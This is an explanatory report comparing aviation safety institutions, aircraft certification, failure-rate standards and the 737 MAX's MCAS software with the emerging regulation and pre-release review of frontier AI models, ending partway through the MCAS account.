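# What AI Governance Can Learn from Aviation Safety: Certification, Accident Investigation and Boards with Engineers

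## Who keeps flying safe, and who does the same jobs for AI?

Several organisations with separate jobs protect airline passengers. Manufacturers design aircraft, a regulator decides whether the designs are safe enough to fly, and a different public body investigates crashes. AI governance is a much younger effort to control the risks of artificial intelligence through laws, company policies and public oversight. It has few settled institutions, and people who write about it often borrow ideas from older industries. For example, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws on aviation's safety reports for lessons on how to monitor AI models in use.

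The comparison mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of aviation's safety jobs have a recognisable counterpart among these companies and the bodies that watch them, but others have none.

### Who does what in aviation

The manufacturer, such as Boeing or Airbus, designs the aircraft and has to show that the design meets the safety rules. The airline buys the aircraft, trains the crews and looks after maintenance. It helps that these are separate companies. An airline loses customers when one of its aircraft crashes, and its pilots and mechanics find faults that did not show up at the factory.

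The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation in the United States. It writes the safety rules, licenses pilots and airlines, and issues a type certificate when it finds that an aircraft design meets those rules. Production and each individual aircraft need further approvals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies designs for the EU, where national authorities do much of the everyday licensing.

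The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a narrower job as an investigating board, a public body that finds the causes of accidents but makes no rules and punishes no one. It can publish its findings and recommend remedies, but recipients may refuse them. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 12,700 recommendations that the board has closed.

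NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Pilots can tell NASA about their own mistakes because it has no power over their licences.

Finally, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for its member states and audits them. The treaty that created ICAO also requires states to investigate accidents, and many do it poorly. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), looked at investigations from 2019 to 2023 and found that states had completed only 63 percent of the reports as the treaty requires. In Africa the share was 19 percent.

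### How the United States separated the jobs

Before 1926, the people who ran air services largely decided for themselves what was safe. In 1919 the Post Office, which ran an air mail service, fired two pilots who refused to fly in heavy fog. Other pilots struck for three days until management let workers at each airfield make the final decision on the weather. Woolard recounts the dispute in *Divided by Design* (2026), an undergraduate honours thesis in history. Insurers later demanded independent inspections of the aircraft they covered.

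Aviation's leaders then asked for federal rules because, according to the FAA's short history of itself, they believed the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without regulation. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Department of Commerce the power to license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce traffic rules, so the operator was no longer the only judge of its own safety. But the act also required the department to foster air commerce and investigate accidents. Woolard argues that the department therefore had a strong incentive to blame the pilot, since blaming the rules would embarrass the department and slow the industry's growth.

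Her argument is about incentives, and the department's record was not all bad. After a 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne, investigators traced it to moisture that had weakened the glue in the wooden wing. The department published the findings, though only under public pressure.

In 1938 Congress partly separated accident investigation from regulation. It created an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority with a three-member Air Safety Board, which investigated accidents and recommended ways to prevent them. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt split the authority in two and gave investigations to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules and regulated fares and routes. After a crash, the board could now have to question its own rules and investigate an airline that was asking it for a new route.

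On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. After more collisions in 1958, that year's Federal Aviation Act created the Federal Aviation Agency, the forerunner of today's FAA. Congress mainly wanted to settle who controlled the airspace, but the act also addressed the conflict of interest in having the Civil Aeronautics Board both write safety rules and investigate crashes. The new agency took over the rule-writing and the board kept the investigations, so the rule-maker no longer judged crashes under its own rules. The board still regulated the business of the airlines whose crashes it investigated.

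That second conflict ended in 1967, when Congress moved investigations to the new NTSB. Its first 185 staff came from the old board's safety bureau, according to the State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*. Yet the NTSB started out inside the Department of Transportation alongside the FAA, which took its present name that year, so one department housed both the regulator and the investigators who might find fault with it. In an article on the NTSB carried by IFALPA (2017), the international federation of pilots' associations, the board's side says that many investigations produce more recommendations to the regulator than to anyone else.

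Congress cut this last tie by passing the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which took effect on 1 April 1975. As quoted by the NTSB, Congress reasoned that an investigating agency had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other government agency. The process had taken 48 years, with a step backwards in 1940.

### The safety record

MIT researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra measure safety by the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight dies on it. According to MIT News' *Study*, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77. The figure improved to one in 750,000 over the next decade, then to one in 1.3 million, one in 2.7 million, one in 7.9 million and, in 2018–22, one in 13.7 million. The risk has roughly halved every ten years and was about 39 times lower in 2018–22 than in 1968–77.

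More recent figures measure fatal accidents per flight. IATA puts the rate at one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–25, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–16. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which covers only jets, shows that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent between the last two decades.

Figures for a single year need more care. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights for 2025, but it leaves out the Air India crash that June because investigators had not yet settled the cause. Boeing leaves it out for the same reason. The crash killed 260 people, about two thirds of the year's airline accident deaths by the count the Flight Safety Foundation reports. Adding it back raises Airbus's figure to four fatal accidents in 35.2 million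 flights, or about 0.11 per million. That happens to match the rate in ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, which reports four fatal accidents and 387 deaths for the year. IATA counts eight fatal accidents under its own definitions. By all these counts, fatal accidents have become so rare that a single crash can noticeably change the year's figures.

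Woolard calls the separation of regulator and investigator the necessary precondition for the improvement in safety. Her best evidence is that US accident rates climbed in the early 1960s, when the FAA had strong powers but there was no independent investigator. The worldwide figures fit her claim less well, since Boeing finds dramatic improvement in the first decade of jet travel, most of which came before the NTSB existed. Barnett credits a combination of things, including collision-avoidance systems, training, and the work of the FAA and the NTSB. That seems the safer reading, because the trend alone cannot show how much each contributed.

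Safety also varies widely between countries. MIT News reports that passengers in the least safe group of countries died at 36.5 times the rate of those in the safest group in 2018–22. Airlines in both groups buy from many of the same manufacturers, so aircraft design is unlikely to account for most of that gap.

### Two kinds of safety board

"Safety board" can mean two very different bodies. The first is a government board that investigates accidents, such as the NTSB. According to the NTSB, the President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the President's party. They work for the public and usually begin work after something has gone wrong.

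The second is inside a company, where a board of directors oversees management on behalf of the owners. The board can set up a safety committee, a smaller group of directors with particular responsibility for safety. The directors meet in private, and they can act before an accident by questioning a product plan, delaying a launch or replacing the chief executive.

Technical members might help either board catch more problems, though the case for having them differs between the two. A technical member is someone whose training or career is in engineering, safety or the science behind the product. NTSB members vote on the probable cause, the board's formal statement of why an accident happened, and can draw on a professional staff of investigators. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* describes a heavy reliance on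 experts from companies with a stake in the outcome. A member who cannot follow the engineering has to rely on the judgment of the staff or those experts.

Company directors are worse placed because they learn most of what they know about the product from the managers they oversee. That is a reason to expect an engineer to make more difference on a company's board than on the government's. But a part-time director sees only a fraction of what an investigator sees, and engineering expertise doesn't help a director catch a fault they never hear about.

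### The nearest counterparts in AI

Frontier developers are AI's equivalent of aircraft manufacturers. The larger ones have published safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which list the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. These are serious documents, but each developer writes its own and can revise it, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to meet a standard that someone else wrote.

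It is harder to say who does the airline's job in AI. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the service, so it does the jobs of both manufacturer and airline. Other companies build their own products on models they did not train. Ansari treats the developer of a model, the company that deploys it, the person who adapts it and the end user as separate parties, any of whom might misuse the model.

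The closest thing to a regulator is the EU's AI Office, a part of the European Commission that oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and developers of such models have extra duties. An airliner needs a type certificate before its first commercial flight, but a developer can release a model without comparable approval from the AI Office. The United States had a reporting requirement that began at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the government has since revoked the executive order behind it. Ansari describes the UK's code of practice as still emerging and without statutory force.

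Ansari's main complaint is that all three instruments base their thresholds on the computing power used to train a model and ignore the power used to run it afterwards, which can also make it more capable. This is like regulating how aircraft are built but largely neglecting how they are flown. The complaint applies to the thresholds, not to the whole AI Act, which separately places duties on companies that put AI to high-risk uses.

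Governments also have testing institutes, notably the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff examine models for dangerous abilities, much as a regulator's engineers examine an aircraft, but they cannot refuse a release. Outside evaluators such as METR, a research non-profit, do similar work when a developer gives them access. The Department of Commerce, which set up the American institute, was also the department charged with both promoting and policing aviation in 1926. The institute has no rules to enforce, but the overlap between promotion and policing would matter much more if Congress gave it some.

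| Job | Who does it in aviation | Nearest counterpart in AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design the product | Boeing, Airbus | Frontier developers, under their own safety frameworks |
| Operate it | Airlines | Often the developer itself, or companies that build on its models |
| Make and enforce the rules | FAA, EASA | The EU's AI Office; no federal equivalent in the US |
| Check the maker's evidence | Engineers at the FAA and EASA | Government testing institutes and outside evaluators, without power to refuse a release |
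| Oversee management from inside | Safety committee of the board of directors | Similar committees at some developers |
| Find the causes of accidents | NTSB | Nobody |
| Collect near misses in confidence | NASA | Nobody |
| Set standards for states and audit them | ICAO | Nobody |

The last three rows need explaining because people do investigate and report AI incidents. When an AI system causes harm, an account may come from the developer, outside experts the developer invites, or an authority deciding whether to punish someone. AI has no standing public body that, like the NTSB, must investigate, has the legal power to obtain the evidence, and plays no part in punishment.

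Reporting has a similar gap. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, but the reports go to the AI Office, and the European Commission can fine the developers. An engineer at an AI company who notices a near miss has no equivalent of NASA to report it to.

Several countries' testing institutes cooperate, but no international agency sets technical standards for AI models and then audits governments on how well they enforce them. No one publishes an accident rate for AI, either. IATA can divide 51 accidents by 38.7 million flights because the industry agrees on what a flight is and counts every one. AI has no agreed unit of use to serve as the denominator, so even a complete list of incidents would not show whether the systems were getting safer.

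## How is an aircraft certified, and could an AI model be certified the same way?

An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new design is safe before the design has an accident record. In the United States, Part 21 of the federal aviation rules sets out the procedure, and Part 25 contains the safety standards for large passenger aircraft. Sovero's *Aircraft Certification* (2026) divides the process into as many as eight phases, though a few steps matter most.

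### From application to certificate

The manufacturer starts by applying to the FAA. For a large aircraft, the application stays valid for five years, and the design has to meet the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applied, so the engineers have a fixed target. A manufacturer that takes longer may have to meet newer rules.

The two sides then agree on the certification basis, which is the list of rules that apply to the design. Where a rule fits badly, the FAA can accept a different solution that is just as safe (an "equivalent level of safety finding") or grant an exemption. When a design has a new feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes extra rules for that design, called special conditions. ARSA (2026), the trade association for aircraft repair stations, lists special conditions from June 2026 for Honeywell's changes to the Boeing 757-200. The changes would open previously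 isolated electronics to outside networks, so the conditions deal with keeping intruders out of those electronics.

The manufacturer then writes a certification plan, which pairs each rule with a way of showing that the design meets it. A calculation is enough for some rules, but others need a physical test. For at least three seconds, the wing has to carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. The manufacturer also has to show that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds through half of the exits. FAA engineers review the results, although approved employees of the manufacturer make many of the findings on the agency's behalf.

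Flight tests come near the end. The manufacturer's pilots fly the aircraft first, and then FAA pilots run their own tests. The aircraft must also complete at least 150 hours of flying that resembles airline service, or at least 300 hours if its type of turbine engine is new to certified aircraft. If the FAA finds that the design meets every rule on the list, it issues the type certificate and sets the operating limits crews must follow.

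### One failure in a billion hours

A wing either holds the load or breaks. Systems such as flight controls and hydraulics are harder to judge, because any part can fail eventually and regulators have to consider how often it will. They therefore sort failures by how bad the result would be and allow the worse ones less often. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) lists the five severity classes. The probabilities allowed for each come from FAA and EASA guidance on Part 25's rule for aircraft systems and its European equivalent.

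| Class of failure | Typical result | Highest average chance per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
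| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion starting from accident records. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, a number they call arbitrary, and divided the risk equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

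Engineers calculate an aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, rather than by observing the aircraft for a billion hours. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion.

One event can disable a system and all its backups. In 1989 debris from a burst engine cut all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa, and 112 people died. The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely engineers think that failure is.

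### Why testing cannot prove the rate

This calculation doesn't work for software, because three computers running the same program contain the same mistakes and can all fail at the same moment. Measuring the failure rate by running the software and counting failures would take too long to be practical.

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e<sup>−λn</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below some value, a tester needs enough hours without a failure that a system failing at that rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of completing them. Setting e<sup>−λn</sup> = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. With no failures, the 300 hours of service-like flying would therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about one failure per 100 hours.

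For a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup>, n has to be 3 billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years to fly that long, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need 1,000 years. The world's airlines together would need about 31 years, based on IATA's count of 38.7 million flights a year and an assumed two and a half hours per flight. A single failure would invalidate the result, and the test would have to start again after any change to the software.

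Two papers from 1993 made this point about software and ruled out the most tempting ways around it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the other versions could outvote one that made a mistake. The versions' failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli showed that proving independence would take as much testing as proving the failure rate directly.

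Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider an observer who knows almost nothing about a system before testing it. If the system runs for t hours without failing, the observer should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours. Anyone who believes in a failure rate of one in a billion per hour must have got most of that confidence from somewhere other than the test.

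### How regulators judge software instead

Confidence in ordinary aircraft software comes from how engineers wrote and checked it. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA and EASA accept. The software's level, from A to E, depends on the worst result a fault could produce. Higher levels require more evidence and more independent checking, but the standard doesn't set a failure rate.

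Much of that evidence concerns traceability. According to Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, engineers at level A must be able to trace each requirement for the aircraft system down through the software requirements to the code and its tests, and trace each piece of code back up to those requirements. Code without a requirement counts as a finding against the manufacturer even if it works, because nobody can say what it is for.

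Test coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also make each decision come out both true and false. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program lowers a flap when the speed is low *and* the pilot has moved the lever, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the flap is lowered. Full coverage doesn't prove that the software is correct, but engineers can use gaps in coverage to decide where to look for problems.

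None of this shows that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators cannot measure a failure rate that low, so they accept careful work instead. The main evidence that this is a good substitute is aviation's safety record since, which is respectable evidence but comes from software whose engineers could explain every line.

### Why learned systems strain the method

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by working through examples, so no engineer writes the rule that turns an input into an output. The FAA says in its roadmap that this breaks the links between requirements and implementation. A designer cannot trace thousands of weights back to the aircraft's requirements. Under DO-178C, almost the whole network would count as code without a requirement.

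Test coverage also stops being a useful measure for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network uses every neuron on every input, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which would gain from easier approval, so their concession is more convincing. In failure analysis, engineers normally list the ways a part can fail and trace the effects of each, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a learned system's odd behaviour in advance.

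Randomness seems a lesser obstacle to certification, though Zietsman attributes much of the difficulty to it because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Engineers can switch the randomness off, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the networks proposed for aircraft respond consistently to similar inputs. Even a network that makes the same mistake every time is hard to certify if nobody knows which inputs cause the mistake.

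The deeper problem is the lack of a complete specification. An engineer can ask for a camera system that recognises runways but cannot write down what a runway looks like in every light and weather, so the training examples have to supply that information. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation regulators in September that the behaviour of such a system may be hard to describe fully through requirements, and that changes in its surroundings or data can affect that behaviour.

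These problems are worse for general-purpose AI models. Nobody can write a complete specification for a product that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions. The same weights also behave differently depending on the instructions, the earlier conversation and the tools attached to the model, and the company that deploys the model often chooses these after the developer has finished testing. No regulator has said which failures of such a model count as catastrophic, or how often each class of failure may happen. An AI developer would therefore have to invent the right-hand columns of the table above, which an aircraft manufacturer knows in advance.

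### Machine learning inside aircraft

Aviation regulators have responded by starting with small systems that can do little harm. The FAA distinguishes between learned systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, and learning systems, which keep changing. It concentrates on learned systems, requires fresh assurance for each new version, and treats learning systems as a research topic.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one of the FAA's early cases. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the software belongs at level D. Collins described the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results to the FAA. They then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an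 issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle questions about a particular project.

This is a real precedent, but an easy case to certify. Unlike a general-purpose model, the network does one job within stated conditions, and engineers have a conventional algorithm to compare it with.

EASA began with general standards. It sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people: level 1 assists a human, level 2 works with one, and level 3 acts with little or no human intervention. It also asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the network performs well enough on cases it has not seen. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first refuse any machine-learning component at software level A or B.

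EASA published its first rule proposal on AI in November 2025 and says it wants a framework that could eventually serve every field of aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to fit the framework to each field's rules. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance on level 3. The draft extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, and to operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). It is for discussion, and a manufacturer cannot yet use it to get a pilotless airliner approved.

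The two regulators need a common standard, because without one a manufacturer has to certify the same network twice. An international committee is writing one, known as ED-324 in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

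The FAA also objects that the draft puts too much weight on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product, a concern that matters for AI models too. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much a small change in the input alters the output, and then show that the deployed system meets them. For ordinary software, regulators had little choice but to rely on the development process. The FAA doesn't yet seem to trust a good training process to produce a good network.

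Engineers might get around some of this by placing a learned system inside a conventional one, where a simple monitor checks the network's output and hands control to a backup if the output looks unsafe. The FAA is studying the idea and asks why, if the backup can guarantee safety, it shouldn't be used all the time. One possible answer is that the network saves fuel or work on ordinary days. But the method requires a safe action for the backup to take and someone who can define "unsafe".

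In 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for certifying the most critical machine-learning systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. Aviation regulators have long experience but no accepted method for certifying a fixed, single-purpose network whose failure could destroy an aircraft, so a new AI regulator is unlikely to have one for a chatbot.

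### Proposals to approve AI models before release

A government could still copy the procedure for certifying aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024), the most literal attempt, proposed that developers should need permission before training any model that would use more than a set, large amount of computing power. The developer would describe the model, estimate how its abilities would grow during training and show that agreed security measures were in place.

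While the regulator monitored the training, it would work with the developer to draw up a certification basis and a plan of experiments, much as the FAA does with a manufacturer. After training, the developer would run the experiments. If the results met every requirement, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating where and how the developer could use the model and which duties would continue after release.

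Approval begins before training because a trained model can be dangerous even if it is never released. Someone can steal it, or the developer can use it internally, whereas an unfinished aircraft in a factory endangers few people outside it. The scheme's weakness is the certification basis. *Certified Safe* lists writing specific and complete requirements, and designing reliable experiments for each, among its main challenges. The FAA can start from decades of rules shaped partly by accidents, but an AI regulator would start with almost none and have to write something close to special conditions for everything.

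The US government has since taken a much lighter approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also reports that the access comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, but *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says it comes before release.

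De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts the case for security reviews but objects to the White House's plan to keep the framework secret. Developers cannot tell beforehand whether the government will want to review their models or what would count as passing. For export controls, she notes, the government has long published technical thresholds, such as the strength of encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Her comparison is persuasive. An airline can trust a type certificate because anyone can read the rules behind it, and a secret review gives the public no similar assurance.

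The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make review compulsory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before their first release, and again after substantial modifications. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

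| | Type certification | *Certified Safe* | Executive order | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Law | Proposal from 2024 | In force, voluntary | Bill in committee |
| Start of review | Application, usually years before service | Before training | After training, for up to 30 days | Before release or after a major change, for 30 to 60 days |
| Standard | Published rules and special conditions | List agreed for each model | Secret | Regulations still to be written |
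| If the government runs late | Manufacturer waits | Developer waits | Developer may release | Developer may release |

The last row shows the sharpest difference. If the FAA needs more time, the aircraft stays on the ground, but under the bill a developer could release a model if the government failed to finish its review on time. De Mooy favours this kind of default because it stops officials from blocking a model indefinitely without giving a reason. However, an overworked agency could end up approving models it hasn't finished reviewing.

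Congress has tried a short deadline before. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse an unsafe medicine. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress lengthened the period to 180 days and let the FDA demand clinical trials. Supporters of the bill could reasonably reply that a slower review could not pass. Even so, the bill's default requires the government to find a danger in time, whereas type certification requires the manufacturer to show that its aircraft is safe.

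### Could a safety case replace the failure rates?

Without a complete rulebook, a reviewer can ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be "this model will not give serious help to someone building a biological weapon". Smaller claims support it, each with its own evidence, and the reviewer can challenge any of them.

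The FAA is exploring something similar for learned systems. It has worked with NASA and industry on three "overarching properties" that such an argument would have to establish. *Intent* means that the engineers have correctly defined what the system should do. *Correctness* means that the system does it under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI, which makes sense because it concerns behaviour that nobody specified.

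Safety cases work best when the developer can argue that a model is incapable of the harm. If skilled testers try hard to get useful help with a weapon, even retraining the model to provide it, and still fail, nobody needs to estimate how often the model would give that help. The argument depends on how hard the testers tried, and it no longer holds once someone finds a better technique or gives the model better tools.

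If a more capable model could do the harm, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards will stop it, so the failure rate matters again. AI has one advantage over aviation here, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which makes large numbers of tests practical. By the 3/n rule, 3 million test conversations without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that failures happen in fewer than one conversation in a million.

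At that rate, a service handling 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 100 failures daily. More importantly, the rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. People who want to misuse a model search for the rare question that works and then share it, whereas weather does not adapt to an aircraft's weaknesses. Even a few billion clean tests would prove little about how often such people would succeed.

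Safety cases can also be bad. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case only the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The work was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so people treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

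An AI developer with a release date has at least as much reason to want to find that its model is safe. A safety case therefore seems a useful substitute for a rulebook, and a partial one for failure rates, as long as someone outside the company has the skill and power to reject it.

Zietsman makes a more modest proposal, which is to apply aviation's standards to the documents that govern an AI system, such as the written instructions a company gives a model. Each document would have to state how someone will check compliance and when the document needs review. He promotes his own framework for doing this, so his claim that many existing documents fall short deserves some caution. Better instructions would help, but they aren't evidence that the model will follow them.

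### What approval costs in time

Type certification is slow. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing's 737 MAX 7 received FAA certification in August 2026 after more than eight years, and that the larger 777X is more than five years behind schedule. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked whether the wait discourages manufacturers from designing new aircraft, and worries that the United States will fall behind China.

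The regulator was not responsible for all of that time. In January 2024 Boeing withdrew its request for an exemption that would have let the MAX 7 enter service with an engine anti-ice system that could overheat, and it had to develop a fix. Certification is meant to delay an aircraft with a defect like that. The FAA was also examining the MAX family more closely after two fatal crashes. The eight years show how long approval can take when things go badly, so they are a poor estimate of the delay the rules normally cause.

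In June 2026 the FAA proposed a rule to speed up certification. According to the US Department of Transportation, it would reduce the number of exemptions, special conditions and equivalent-safety findings that projects need. The FAA would write the ones it grants most often into the standard rules, so manufacturers would no longer have to negotiate them each time. NATA's *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026) lists cabin layouts, evacuation and placards among the subjects covered. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* quotes the FAA as expecting lower costs with equal or better safety. Comments closed on 24 September, and Ryan reports that the agency has given no date for a final rule.

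Certification can get faster as a regulator gains experience. A new aircraft feature first needs special conditions, which take time to write. After the FAA has written similar conditions for several designs, it knows enough to turn them into a general rule, which is a sensible reform. An AI regulator would start without rules developed this way, so its first reviews would probably be its slowest or most superficial.

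Frontier developers release new models every few months. At one every four months, a company would release 24 models in the eight years that the MAX 7 took. No government is likely to accept that delay for a technology it considers important for national security, and the approved model would be obsolete by then, making the review useless. Reviews of 30 to 60 days fit the schedule much better. They leave time to test for a few known dangers but not to negotiate a standard from scratch, so a regulator would have to set the requirements before the model arrived.

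It would also have to decide what happens when a developer changes an approved model. Aviation has a rule for the software tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft systems. Zietsman explains that when a tool is used in new conditions, it stays approved only if the applicant shows that they are equivalent to the old ones. When the tool itself changes, the applicant has to work out which earlier evidence still holds and renew the rest. An AI regulator could use the same rule, so that a small update needs a short review and a developer cannot rely on earlier tests for a model that has since gained new abilities.

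## Who checks the manufacturer's own safety work?

The FAA employs too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets approved employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking and make safety findings on its behalf, a practice called delegation. Delegation was in use for most of the time that flying was becoming so safe. It also played a part in the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

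### How delegation works

The main arguments for delegation are expertise and the cost of replacing it. The engineers who designed a flight-control computer usually know it best. In 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that doing all the certification work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at each manufacturer, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists in their field. In 2005 it adopted the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a whole department of the company. The FAA approves the department's procedures and supervises its work, but at the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing chose the department's members, paid them and decided their promotions. An FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in the department.

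The FAA always does some certification work itself. It decides which rules apply to a design, writes special conditions, grants exemptions and issues the type certificate. It also decides which of the remaining compliance findings to delegate, and it should keep those about new or especially dangerous features. It can delegate more as a project goes on, as it did with the 737 MAX. To choose well, the FAA has to know which features are new or especially dangerous, and it learns most of that from the manufacturer.

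### A small system that grew

The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of a design that the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing gave it larger engines and mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose pointed steeply upwards, the engine housings produced extra lift, and the nose tended to rise more easily than the rules allow.

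Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any action by the pilot. The software relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX has two vanes that measure this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. An earlier version on Boeing's military tanker had compared readings from two.

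Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. The software acted only if the angle of attack and the force of the turn were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test flights showed that the aircraft also needed it at low speed. A slow aircraft can reach a high angle of attack without a hard turn, so Boeing's engineers removed the condition on the force of the turn. The stabiliser also has less effect at low speed, so they raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

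After these changes, one faulty vane was enough to set off MCAS in ordinary flight. Each time a pilot used the trim switch to bring the nose back up, MCAS could also activate again five seconds later and move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees.

### Why one sensor seemed acceptable

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which allows one failure per 100,000 flight hours. Regulators can accept a design that relies on a single sensor when its failure would be major. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the limit would have been one per billion flight hours, and a separate rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have prohibited the design.

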